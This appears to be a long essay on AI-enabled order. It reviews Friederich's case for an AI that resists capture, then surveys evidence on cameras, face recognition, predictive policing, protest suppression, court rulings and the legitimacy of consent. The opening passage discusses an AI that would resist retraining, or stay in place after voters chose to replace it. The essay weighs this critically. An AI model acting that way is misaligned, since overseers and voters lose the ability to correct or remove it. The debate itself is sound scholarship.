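Friederich doubts that ordinary regulation would be enough. A democracy could let only elected leaders use the most powerful systems, and only for approved purposes. But an obedient AI would help a leader who broke those rules, and the people trying to stop the leader would not have equally powerful AI. If several countries or companies had rival systems, that might prevent any one of them from ruling the world, but it could lead to war and would not stop each from becoming a dictatorship at home.

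Friederich's alternative is AI that would promote human welfare, respect human and civil rights, and resist capture by any individual or faction, rather than simply obey anyone. He calls it an "intergenerational social project" and compares it to a university that keeps its academic freedom or a constitutional court that does not take orders from the government. The state or private companies might own it, as they do electricity grids. It would probably have preferences of its own, perhaps about the kinds of cities people live in. People would accommodate these in return for its help, a relationship he calls symbiosis.

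Friederich identifies a gap in much of the discussion of AI safety, since an AI that perfectly obeys a tyrant is not safe for anybody else. But his proposal has serious problems. Engineers would have to give an AI independent goals and get them right, because the independence that let it resist a tyrant would also let it resist people who had found a mistake in those goals. With obedient AI, people at least have a chance to correct the error. Someone would also have to choose the AI's original goals, and that group would have the lasting influence that he wants to deny to everyone.

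One answer is to begin with obedient AI and make it independent once engineers understand it better. Friederich considers this but points out that the people in control would by then be very powerful and might refuse to give up that control. He also recognises that his own plan works best if democracies develop AGI before dictatorships do, which could encourage democracies to rush and so make accidents more likely. He has since come to think that development may have to slow down radically.

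If AI only refused to help with a seizure of power, as Anthropic asks of Claude, people could still correct mistakes, but a ruler could retrain it until it stopped refusing. Friederich's AI would be harder to capture because it would fight back. It would therefore have to judge whether the public wanted to change it or a ruler had manipulated them into asking. Suppose that after fifty years, 60 per cent of voters chose to replace it after a campaign it considered dishonest. If it accepted the result, a skilful enough demagogue could get it removed, but if it stayed, the voters would have learned that they could not remove it.

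## What AI surveillance has done to order and liberty so far

Police have used cameras, face recognition and crime-predicting software for years, and researchers have measured some of the effects on crime, protest and free expression. These tools are much weaker than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, and nobody has yet built an AI that could guard a constitution for centuries. Few of the studies can firmly separate the effect of surveillance from other changes at the time.

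### Cameras and ordinary crime

The largest body of evidence concerns closed-circuit television (CCTV). In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), Eric Piza and colleagues pooled 76 evaluations that compared crime before and after cameras were installed, in areas with and without them. The pooled result amounts to a fall in crime of about 10 per cent, according to Gaffney, Jolliffe and White's *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (2023). For violent crime, which 29 of the evaluations measured, the fall was about 4 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Cameras worked best in car parks, where they cut crime by more than a third.

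Cameras reduced crime when somebody watched them live, but had almost no effect when they only recorded. Crime also fell much more when the authorities added several other measures, such as lighting and security guards. Where cameras were the only change, crime fell slightly, and the fall might have been due to chance. An older study of 13 English schemes helps explain why. Some control rooms had no direct line to the police, so staff who saw a crime could only dial 999 and wait their turn.

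AI could watch every camera, so the difference in effect between watched and unwatched cameras roughly indicates what it might add. That difference is useful but far short of the almost perfect enforcement that both supporters and critics of AI-enabled order imagine. Even this estimate is uncertain, because Gaffney and colleagues gave the review a low rating on a standard quality checklist, the results varied widely from place to place, and the average evaluation followed crime for less than 18 months.

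Surveillance may not benefit everyone equally either. In China, cameras made established residents feel safer, but made migrants feel safer only if they had strong social ties, according to the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*.

### Face recognition and crime prediction

A camera with face recognition can also look for a particular person, which is very hard for a guard watching fifty screens. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) uses data from 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 to compare changes in crime in cities that had adopted the technology with changes in cities that had not yet adopted it. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and the researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

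The largest reductions came in the cities that adopted face recognition earliest, perhaps because police get better at using it with practice. But the technology was very inaccurate in the early 2000s, so it is at least as likely that the first departments to buy it were also improving in other ways.

Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) found a less favourable result on race. They compared police departments across 1,136 American cities in 2016, matching those that used face recognition with similar ones that did not. The departments that used it arrested more Black people and fewer white people. Both findings can be true, since one concerns arrests for violence and the other concerns arrests in general. The 2022 study covers only one year, however, so it cannot show whether the disparity existed before the technology.

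Police forces make stronger claims. In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police ran a pilot of fixed cameras with live face recognition from October 2025 to March 2026. It led to 173 arrests in 24 operations, or one every 35 minutes, including arrests of people wanted for kidnap and rape, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. This is good evidence that the system finds wanted people quickly, which matters to their victims. But it is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, since police chose Croydon for its high crime rate, and unusually high rates often fall anyway.

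London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per head on record, and the force's commissioner also gave face recognition some of the credit for this, Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports. But murder was falling in many other places. The US homicide rate in 2025 was probably the lowest since at least 1900, and the researchers who made that estimate warned against crediting any single policy, according to Kiowa County Press' *Crime continues historic decline as homicide rates approach century lows*. In Detroit, homicides fell from 252 in 2023 to 203 in 2024, while police cut their face recognition searches from about 100 to 28.

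The record of predictive policing is worse. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) reviewed 161 studies of software that forecasts where crime will happen. Only six tested the software in the field and also checked whether crime had moved nearby. Most of the rest tested predictions against old data, which cannot show that a patrol prevented crime. Los Angeles dropped its best-known program, PredPol, in 2020 after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. An analysis of about 23,600 predictions by PredPol's successor for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*.

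Such software can also reinforce errors in its data. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, but police patrol one more heavily and record 30 offences there and 10 in the other. Software trained on those records will send three-quarters of the patrols to the first district, where officers will again find more offences. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that the risk is greater when the data include crimes that officers discover themselves as well as those the public reports. Relying on public reports can also skew the data, because some communities call the police much less than others.

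### Surveillance and protest in China

Face recognition seems to have had a clearer effect on protest than on crime. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads Chinese local governments to buy the technology, and whether unrest then falls. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from news reports, and compared these with police and security contracts from a database of nearly three million government purchases.

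When a prefecture (a large administrative district) had more unrest than usual in one quarter, its security agencies bought more face recognition in the next. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much something varies) led to a rise of about a fifth of a standard deviation in these purchases. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying face recognition, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs.

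The effect on later protest was harder to measure because troubled places buy the most surveillance, so a simple comparison could make surveillance look like a cause of trouble. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which officials can't control. They tested whether protest-friendly weather led to a smaller increase in protests where the police already had a lot of face recognition.

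An increase of one standard deviation in face recognition did reduce the effect of the weather, by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where police had built up cameras along with the software, while cameras without the software made no difference. AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local governments.

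The main weakness is that, unlike the weather, the purchases of face recognition were not random. A police force that invests in the technology may also have become better at intimidating organisers in ways that contracts don't record. The basic estimate is also statistically weak, though less so when the researchers allow for differences in population. The news reports come from a country that censors its press, although the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

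Later research found a similar result and helps explain it. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper on the programme of an August 2026 conference, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in China and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce a city's total, but they discouraged protests within about 200 metres, some of which may have moved a few streets away. The researchers conclude that visible cameras mostly make people careful about where they gather, while face recognition lets police find organisers before a crowd forms. This study is also open to the objection that cities choose how much surveillance to buy.

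Local governments in China employ "grid workers" to monitor households and settle disputes. Some of these workers used to neglect the work or invent their reports. Many cities now track them by satellite and make them upload live photographs from their patrols. Using 51,611 government contracts, the sociologist Han Zhang's team found that cities that introduced this monitoring had fewer protests afterwards, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026).

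Zhang's finding complicates the argument that rulers will stay dependent on people until machines can replace their police. A ruler depends on officials partly because he cannot see what they do. If software shows him who skipped a patrol or went easy on a neighbour, he can keep his human staff even as they lose much of their power to restrain him.

Other governments can buy the same tools. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China sold the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years when they faced unrest, and their elections and other institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time.

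In the Taipei Times (2024), the researchers describe both the purchase of surveillance AI and the deterioration as results of a government's attempt to gain more control, so the technology did not necessarily cause the deterioration. They saw a similar pattern in weaker democracies and autocracies that bought from the United States, though that estimate is less precise. They found no such decline in mature democracies that bought surveillance AI.

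### Measuring what people do not say

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they think someone may be watching. It is hard to measure because there is no record of the posts people decided not to write.

The best studies use sudden changes in surveillance. In April 2022 the Chinese social media platform Weibo began to display users' locations. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) compares comments before and after the change. Users abroad, whom the policy seemed designed to embarrass, kept commenting as before. Users in China became less willing to comment on events in other provinces, partly because other users attacked them for where they came from. The study suggests that exposure to other citizens can silence people as effectively as exposure to the state, but Shanghai was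 under a strict COVID-19 lockdown at the time, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison less reliable.

Older American research found effects on reading and speech. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) tracked 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Their readership dropped abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much data the National Security Agency was collecting. We can't tell from page views why people stopped reading, though articles on less sensitive subjects did not have the same drop.

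In Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016), 255 people read about an American air strike, and some of them also saw a reminder that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made some participants, mainly those who considered the surveillance justified, less willing to give an opinion they thought was unpopular. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would post.

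Threats of surveillance can also fail. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban the Budapest Pride march and use face recognition to identify anyone who attended. More than 100,000 people are thought to have marched that June, far more than in earlier years, and the police later said they would not fine the marchers. The marchers had the mayor's support and safety in numbers. People considering whether to join a new group's first small meeting have neither, and the Chinese studies suggest that face recognition does most to prevent protest at this stage.

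### Abuses in democracies and autocracies

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) follows six AI systems from design to use. Police use three of them: a network of number-plate cameras run by the American company Flock Safety, British vans with live face recognition, and a platform that combines data on residents of Xinjiang, China. The others are an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, the Israeli military's target-selection system Lavender, and Sfera, a face recognition system in the Moscow metro. Many of the features that enable abuse appeared in both democracies and autocracies, although the researchers had expected them to differ sharply.

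These systems commonly had safeguards that existed mainly on paper. The Israeli military says that analysts check each of Lavender's targets against international law, but journalists reported that some analysts spent about 20 seconds on each and confirmed only that the target was male. American police must give a reason when they search Flock's records, but investigators found that many of the reasons were too vague to audit.

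Ownership of surveillance data was also spread so widely that nobody was clearly responsible for it. Flock's customers include businesses and residents' associations, which own the data from their cameras and can share it informally with the police. Some federal agencies have used such arrangements to get round state laws. When data has thousands of separate owners, a parliament has no equivalent of the minister it could question about a central database.

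The study's main weakness is its selection of cases. Sania and colleagues chose systems that they could classify as surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and looked for features that enabled abuse. They left features that prevented abuse for later research. The study therefore cannot show how common such abuse is or whether democracies limit it better. One of its cases suggests that they sometimes do. Amsterdam shut down its welfare program after tests showed that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others.

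### From metro fares to protest arrests

Moscow introduced Sfera to the public as a modern way to pay for the metro by looking at a camera instead of using a card. According to reports that Sania and colleagues collected, police had used it by 2022 to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters said that police also detained them preventively before major public holidays, when they had no protest planned.

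Several ordinary decisions made it possible. The system could draw on databases from outside law enforcement, including passport records. A 2022 law limited how organisations could keep and share biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a map of the face), but exempted the police and security services. Passengers already walked past the cameras, so nobody had to build a new surveillance network.

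Moscow police were already using face recognition in the metro in 2019, so they probably intended the cameras for their own use from the start, and fare payment made them easier to accept. That should worry people elsewhere at least as much as an unplanned change of purpose would, because a rule that limits a system to its stated purpose gives little protection if the government can state an innocent one.

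### What court challenges have won

The people Moscow police have identified with face recognition include Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the metro in 2019 with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using the technology to find and arrest a peaceful protester had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had already left the European human rights system, so the ruling did little to restrain its police.

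Courts have achieved more where governments obey them. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Sonia Katyal describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. A contractor's secret algorithm cut her Medicaid funding from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to keep living in her family's home. A federal court agreed that the cut violated due process, because the contractor had not revealed what the algorithm considered or given a reason for her result. Under that ruling, a state could still use an algorithm if it explained the rules and the result.

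In 2020, Dutch campaigners won a case against SyRI, a government program that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud. A court in The Hague struck down the program's legal basis because people had no adequate way to check how it worked. That year, Britain's Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully because its officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and later resumed using the technology.

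In Detroit, three people sued after face recognition misidentified them, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. One of them, Robert Williams, spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he did not commit. Under his 2024 settlement, police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone. They used the technology nine times in 2025, 91 per cent less than in 2023, but told BridgeDetroit that they had no figures on how often it had led to an arrest or a conviction. A city council would therefore have lacked the information it needed to decide whether the searches had been worth the wrongful arrests.

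Most of these claimants won better procedures, and the authorities could continue once they adopted them. That still counts as accountability in Bovens's sense, since officials had to explain themselves and faced consequences. But each case began with someone who had discovered that a machine was involved, and people whom an algorithm ranks lower for help or higher for inspection may never find out.

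### The law in the United States and the European Union

The United States has no general federal law on police use of face recognition, so the rules depend on the state or city. The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, provides some protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme that photographed most of the city from the air, because it let police reconstruct people's movements over several weeks.

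These rulings concern long-term tracking of individuals, and it is less clear how they apply to a single face recognition search. They also do not settle whether the government may buy data from commercial brokers, which is one of the legal gaps behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Katyal cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's view that the Constitution only weakly constrains the government's use of AI. Claimants struggle to prove that an algorithm singled them out, and the companies that make the algorithms often say the details are trade secrets.

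The European Union has stricter rules. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places. The three main exceptions are finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Each use needs a basis in national law and approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency the approval can come afterwards. The Act also prohibits using a profile or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. It does not ban software that predicts where crimes will occur.

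The Act has large gaps, however. It does not apply to systems used only for national security or defence, and it lets police run face recognition on recorded video under looser conditions than on live video. Rights groups argued that Hungary's Pride law violated the Act, but the march took place before any court had settled the question. The Act gives Europeans much firmer rights against routine street surveillance than Americans have, but it offers them much less protection when a government calls its critics a security threat.

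### El Salvador without AI

El Salvador shows how much order a government can produce with soldiers, police and prisons. In 2015 the country had more than 100 homicides per 100,000 people, among the highest rates in the world. By 2024 the official rate was 1.9, lower than in the United States.

Much of that fall came before the state of exception. The rate was already about 18 in 2021, the year before the mass arrests began. Some of the decline may have come from secret deals with the gangs. In 2021, the US Treasury accused Salvadoran officials of negotiating such deals, which the government denied. After gangs killed 87 people in three days in March 2022, the government declared the state of exception. Homicides then fell by a further nine-tenths in less than three years. The official count leaves out people killed by the security forces, but no plausible correction would erase a drop that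 large.

The loss of liberty has also been unusually large. The authorities have detained nearly 94,000 people since then, about one in 65 Salvadorans. Bukele himself said in late 2024 that they had released 8,000 innocent people. In 2023 the assembly allowed prosecutors to try up to 900 defendants together, which makes it almost impossible for a judge to consider the evidence against each person.

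Most Salvadorans appear to accept this. Bukele won about 85 per cent of the vote in 2024, and polls have regularly put his approval above 80 per cent. People who lived for years under gangs that extorted and murdered them have good reason to be grateful. But police can hold someone on an anonymous tip, so it is hard to know how freely critics answer pollsters.

The courts lost their independence before the crackdown. On its first day, in May 2021, the new assembly dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general. A few months later it forced about a third of the country's judges into retirement, so no court could stop the mass arrests when they began. The 2025 amendment that ended presidential term limits also lengthened the term from five years to six and brought the next election forward to 2027.

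A supporter of AI-enabled order could argue that better surveillance would have spared many of the innocent, and this is probably right. Police who could reliably tell a gang member from his neighbour would not have needed arrest quotas or anonymous tips. But better surveillance would not have restored the judges, and a government with the same popularity and better tools could have targeted its critics as precisely as gang members.

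### What a more capable system would change

The evidence on crime is a poor guide to whether AI could prevent a catastrophe. Researchers can tell that cameras reduce theft in car parks because such thefts are common. Attempts to release a deadly pathogen are so rare that no trial could measure whether surveillance prevents them, and a system that stopped only one plot in ten would be nearly useless. Trials on common crimes also show little about how many false alarms a search for one plotter in a million would produce.

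The evidence on protest is more relevant to a stronger system. To prevent a demonstration, police need only find a few organisers early, and fairly basic face recognition already seems to help them do it. AI that could also read messages and work out who trusts whom should help them more. AsiaNews (2026) reported on a Chinese patent for a system to detect gathering crowds and rising tension from cameras, microphones and official reports, though a patent shows only what its designers hope to do. The studies of protest come from a state with no independent courts or legal opposition, so they do not show that the same tools would reduce protest in London.

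More capable AI would also remove some present harms and worsen others. Better software would have spared Robert Williams his night in a cell and made fewer mistakes about Amsterdam's welfare claimants. In Moscow, it would have helped the police find more of the protesters they were looking for. In Xinjiang, according to Sania and colleagues, the authorities used fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain, even though advanced software collected the data. They could detain people on a huge scale without highly capable AI because they had a great deal of information and nobody could refuse them.

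Greater accuracy could even weaken oversight in democracies. Detroit tightened its rules after innocent people could prove that the software had mistaken them for someone else. If a system almost never made such mistakes, few people could bring that kind of claim. Government critics whom it correctly identified would instead have to persuade a court that nobody should have been looking for them.

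## Whether changed institutions and values could make it acceptable

People who object to AI-enabled order usually value privacy and want a say in how they are governed. Later generations might be less dangerous, which would give an authority less to watch for, or they might just mind being watched less. Either change would reduce conflict over policing, but only the first would reduce the need for it. Under the second, surveillance would continue without objection.

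### Making people less dangerous

Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives, which he calls preference modification, would do little to stabilise a world in which almost anyone could make a devastating weapon. If one person could destroy civilisation, reforming every would-be attacker except one would achieve nothing. Even if it took an attacker in each of several hundred cities, there could easily be that many.

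Suppose 8,000 people would use such a weapon, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall within each of the roughly 13 doublings from one to 8,000 (one to two, two to four, and so on). Halving the number of attackers removes only the last doubling, so it cuts the risk by about 8 per cent, in line with Bostrom's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. A programme that reformed 99.9 per cent of the attackers would leave eight, and almost a quarter of the risk would remain.

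Ordinary crime is different, because if half of a city's burglars gave up, it would have roughly half as many burglaries. A society whose members became more honest could therefore manage with far fewer police and cameras for everyday purposes, but it would have nearly as much reason as before to build Bostrom's Panopticon.

Bostrom thinks modifying people's preferences would help more when only a few people or governments have the dangerous technology. A new biological weapon might at first require skills found only in one type of laboratory, and closer screening of job applicants there could provide a few years of protection. Two nuclear rivals would be much safer if they regarded each other the way Finland and Sweden do. He is less hopeful about using preference modification against small harms that add up. Suppose a polluting fuel would devastate the world if half its people used it,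 and most people would use it if it saved them at least 1 per cent of their income. Raising that threshold to 2 per cent would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

He concludes that changing motives offers very partial protection at best, unless somebody re-engineers human nature worldwide. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups and cannot cope with modern weapons, so scientists should look for biomedical ways to improve it. But an authority that could alter everyone's motives would be more dangerous than one that only watched people, because it could also remove their wish to object.

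### How technology changes morals

People's values also change without anyone planning it. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra studies what he calls techno-moral change, in which a new technology alters the moral standards used to judge it. The contraceptive pill, for example, made sex much less likely to lead to pregnancy, which weakened one of the main arguments against sex outside marriage. Anyone who judged the pill by the morals of 1960 was using a standard that the pill would soon help change. In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (2009), Swierstra and two colleagues tried to anticipate such shifts by imagining how moral debate might develop around a pill for obesity.

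Danaher and Sætra's *Mechanisms of Techno-moral Change* (2023) describes several ways technology can change people's values. It can give people new options, make a choice easier, shift the balance of power between them, or alter what they expect of one another. Location sharing on phones shows how this might work with surveillance. Once a parent can easily check where a child is, never checking may begin to seem careless. Once most teenagers share their location, one who switches it off may seem to be hiding something.

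In *Axiological Futurism* (axiology is the theory of value), Danaher argues that researchers should study the future of values systematically, as they already study future technology. Forecasts can go badly wrong if they assume that people with 22nd-century machines will still have 21st-century morals. He develops a model of the range of values people are likely to explore over the coming decades, but predicting that people will hold a value does not show that they will be right to hold it.

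Today's attachment to privacy and voting is fairly recent. *The Right to Privacy* (1890), by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, made privacy a subject of American law after portable cameras and gossip newspapers had begun to expose people in new ways. John Stuart Mill, a great defender of liberty, opposed the secret ballot in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) because he thought voters should answer to one another for their choices. Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872, and few democrats would now give it up. People in 2126 might find privacy or general elections as odd as Mill's view seems today.

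This is a good reason not to treat present values as final, but it doesn't support any particular replacement. Warren and Brandeis wanted more privacy because technology had newly threatened it, and by their reasoning stronger surveillance would justify stronger protection. The argument also counts against any order that locks in its own values, since doing so would stop the moral change that the order's defenders appeal to.

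### When acceptance does not count

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox's wants have adjusted, without his noticing, to what he can get. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately shaping one's own character, as when someone who can no longer travel sets out to enjoy local walks. He also points out that necessity cannot explain why people want to do something if they are free to do it or not. If someone could easily switch off a camera and leaves it on, that is much better evidence that she accepts it than anything she says about a camera she cannot switch off.

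The economist Amartya Sen worries that people deprived for a long time may stop complaining. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a 1944 health survey of Singur, near Calcutta, conducted a year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, though they were generally worse off. A government that relied on these answers to assign doctors would have given priority to the men. Similarly, people who have lived under surveillance all their lives might report no loss of liberty because they have never learned to expect liberty.

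*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, by the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), applies a related idea to political power. Williams begins with Hobbes's problem of how to secure order and safety, which he calls the first political question. To be legitimate, a state must solve this problem without becoming part of it. If it claims authority over people and says they would be wrong to fight back, it owes each of them a justification that goes beyond its strength. Williams calls this the basic legitimation demand. Ancient Sparta did not even try to meet it for the helots, the people it held in servitude. At one time, new Spartan officials would formally declare war on them on taking office. In Williams's view, the helots' so-called revolts were simply attempts to fight back.

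Coercion can also train people to accept it, so Williams adds what he calls the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if it was produced by the power being justified. He thinks the principle is sound but admits that "produced by" is hard to define. Newey explains in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that Williams tries to settle this by asking whether people would still accept their rulers if the rulers could not use force against them. This helps in principle, but nobody can observe the answer while the rulers can still use force.

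Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that the principle concerns how people formed their beliefs, not whether anyone dominates them. Members of a housing cooperative might approve of its managers only because of the managers' flattering newsletter without being dominated, since they could still vote the managers out next month. So a good test of acceptance should also cover what people can do if they change their minds.

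Williams argues that only liberal states can meet the demand for legitimation "now and around here", partly because people no longer believe the stories that used to justify hierarchies. He accepts that non-liberal states could be legitimate in the past, and thinks it would be silly to condemn every earlier state for not being liberal. By the same reasoning, some form of AI-enabled order might be acceptable in a future society, provided people there genuinely accepted it.

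### A test for acceptance

These arguments suggest four conditions that acceptance should meet before it counts in an authority's favour:

- Informed: people know what the authority watches, how often it makes mistakes and what the alternatives are.
- Independent: they formed their views with the help of schools, news and organisations that the authority does not control.
- Revocable: they can withdraw their acceptance and change the system without ruinous costs.
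- Safe to refuse: people who still object can speak, organise and go to court without losing their livelihood or liberty.

Two hypothetical countries, Alder and Birch, each have ten million adults. In both, AI reads private messages and watches every street, crime is very low, and 90 per cent of people tell pollsters they approve.

| Condition | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | An independent office publishes the number of people wrongly stopped | The authority publishes only the crimes it has prevented |
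| Independent | Rival broadcasters and schools criticise the system | The authority runs the schools and selects the news |
| Revocable | The system lapses every six years unless voters renew it, and one province went without it for three years before voting to restore it | The law provides no way to end it |
| Safe to refuse | Objectors have a political party, and police need a warrant to read their messages | Objectors lose their travel permits |

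Alder's 90 per cent approval is good evidence that its authority has a right to rule, because people in one province have lived without the system and chose to bring it back. The approval in Birch is much weaker evidence, since the poll would look the same if people were frightened or had never heard a serious argument against the system. Birch's people may still be sincere, and even happier than people in Alder.

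Even in Alder, a million people do not approve, and the other nine million cannot consent for them. Alder can give them partial exemptions because its system prevents ordinary crime. If the system existed to stop anyone from releasing a pathogen, a million exemptions would defeat its purpose. Alder would then have to protect objectors by letting them campaign and sue, and by using the least intrusive search that worked, such as screening DNA orders instead of private messages. The authority would still watch them against their will, much as governments tax people who object to taxes. This may be justifiable, but only because of the danger, since the objectors have not consented.

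Alder's acceptance could also weaken with time. After sixty years, few voters would remember life before the system. If the company that ran it also supplied the country's AI tutors, young people might approve of the system for the same reasons people in Birch do, even though every law in the table still applied.

### Whether any values would pass

An obvious objection is that some kind of power shapes everyone's values, whether it belongs to parents, churches, employers, advertisers or democratic governments. Since 2014, the British government has expected schools in England to promote "fundamental British values", including democracy. If people's acceptance of an authority never counted when that authority had helped to produce it, English people's support for democracy would not count either.

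This is a convincing objection to a strict version of Williams's principle, but independence can be a matter of degree. A pupil in England also hears from relatives, newspapers and political parties that want to change how the country is governed, and she can join them when she grows up. Independence depends on how much of the influence comes from the authority that people are judging, and on whether they regularly meet others who disagree with it. AI could greatly reduce that independence if one system taught a child, chose her news and kept her company in the evenings. It could also help, by giving a child in a closed community access to arguments that nobody around her would make.

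The idea of adaptive preferences can also become an excuse for ignoring people. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader warns that outsiders often mistake a sensible bargain for a distorted value. A woman may accept a family rule she knows is unfair because it gets her something she needs more. Authorities can misuse the idea too, for example by dismissing their critics as victims of foreign propaganda. So the test is best used only to decide how much support an authority can claim from public approval, not to overrule what people want on the ground that they don't really want it.

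### How Londoners came to accept the police

The police were once a feared form of surveillance, but most people eventually accepted them. When Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, created the Metropolitan Police in 1829, many Londoners expected French-style spies or an army in disguise. Peel and the first two commissioners designed the force to calm these fears. Constables wore a uniform so that they would not look like spies, and it was blue to distinguish them from soldiers. They normally carried a truncheon but no gun, and had instructions to be civil.

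This did not work at once. In 1833, police broke up a political meeting at Cold Bath Fields, and someone stabbed Constable Robert Culley to death. The coroner's jury ruled it justifiable homicide, and admirers celebrated the jurors as heroes. A higher court later quashed the verdict. That same year, Parliament investigated Sergeant William Popay, who had joined a radical group in disguise and urged its members to take more extreme positions. The force dismissed him. It did not set up a permanent detective branch until 1842, and police officers could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1887.

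By the middle of the 20th century, the police were very popular. When the anthropologist Geoffrey Gorer surveyed newspaper readers for *Exploring English Character* (1955), about three-quarters strongly appreciated them. In *The Politics of the Police* (1985), the criminologist Robert Reiner attributes much of this popularity to policies such as strict discipline, minimal force, staying out of party politics and helping people with everyday problems. But he also thinks it mattered that working-class people were gaining political rights and a larger share of the country's wealth. It is hard to say how much each of these changes contributed, because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

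Historians dispute several parts of the usual story of "policing by consent". Police forces often quote nine principles that Robert Peel supposedly wrote, such as that the police are the public and the public are the police. Susan Lentz and Robert Chaires's *The Invention of Peel's Principles* (2007) found no good evidence that he wrote them and traced such lists to 20th-century textbooks. Robert Storch's *The Plague of the Blue Locusts* (1975) describes riots and lasting resentment in northern English towns, where the new police interfered with working-class people's drinking and street life. In Ireland, the British government relied on an armed constabulary.

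Londoners did not consent beforehand either. Parliament created the force when few men and no women could vote, and local ratepayers had to pay for police who answered to the Home Secretary. The force did better on the other conditions. Newspapers attacked it freely, juries could side against it, and Parliament could expose a man like Popay. As more people gained the vote, the public could also withdraw its acceptance more easily.

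An AI authority could not easily follow this example. Londoners could see a constable coming. A few thousand constables could also do little in a city of well over a million people unless witnesses came forward, so the police had a practical reason to earn people's goodwill. An authority whose cameras recognise everyone needs witnesses much less, and people cannot tell from looking at a camera what its software is searching for.

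### East Germany's hidden majority

By 1989, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers, together roughly one in every 60 people in East Germany. Official election results were a poor measure of public acceptance. In the local elections of May 1989, the authorities announced that 98.85 per cent of voters had backed the official list of candidates, but activists who watched the counting in some places found many more votes against it than officials reported.

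That autumn, hundreds of thousands of people marched against the government, and in January 1990 a crowd stormed the Stasi's headquarters in Berlin. In the country's first free election, in March, the former ruling party won 16.4 per cent under a new name. The fall from nearly 99 per cent shows that the earlier result was a poor measure of public support, even though some voters had doubtless changed their minds in those ten months and the election was largely about reunification with the West.

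The economist Timur Kuran explains such collapses in *Now Out of Never* (1991). People who oppose a government hide their views partly because everyone else seems to support it, and their silence misleads others in turn. Once enough people protest openly, others discover that they are not alone. In a poll taken after the revolution, 76 per cent of East Germans said it had completely surprised them. Although the Stasi had gathered enormous amounts of information about individuals, ordinary citizens did not know what their neighbours really thought.

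Surveillance also seems to have done lasting harm in East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties in different Stasi districts, whose offices had recruited informers at different rates. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and were less involved in politics, and their local economies did worse.

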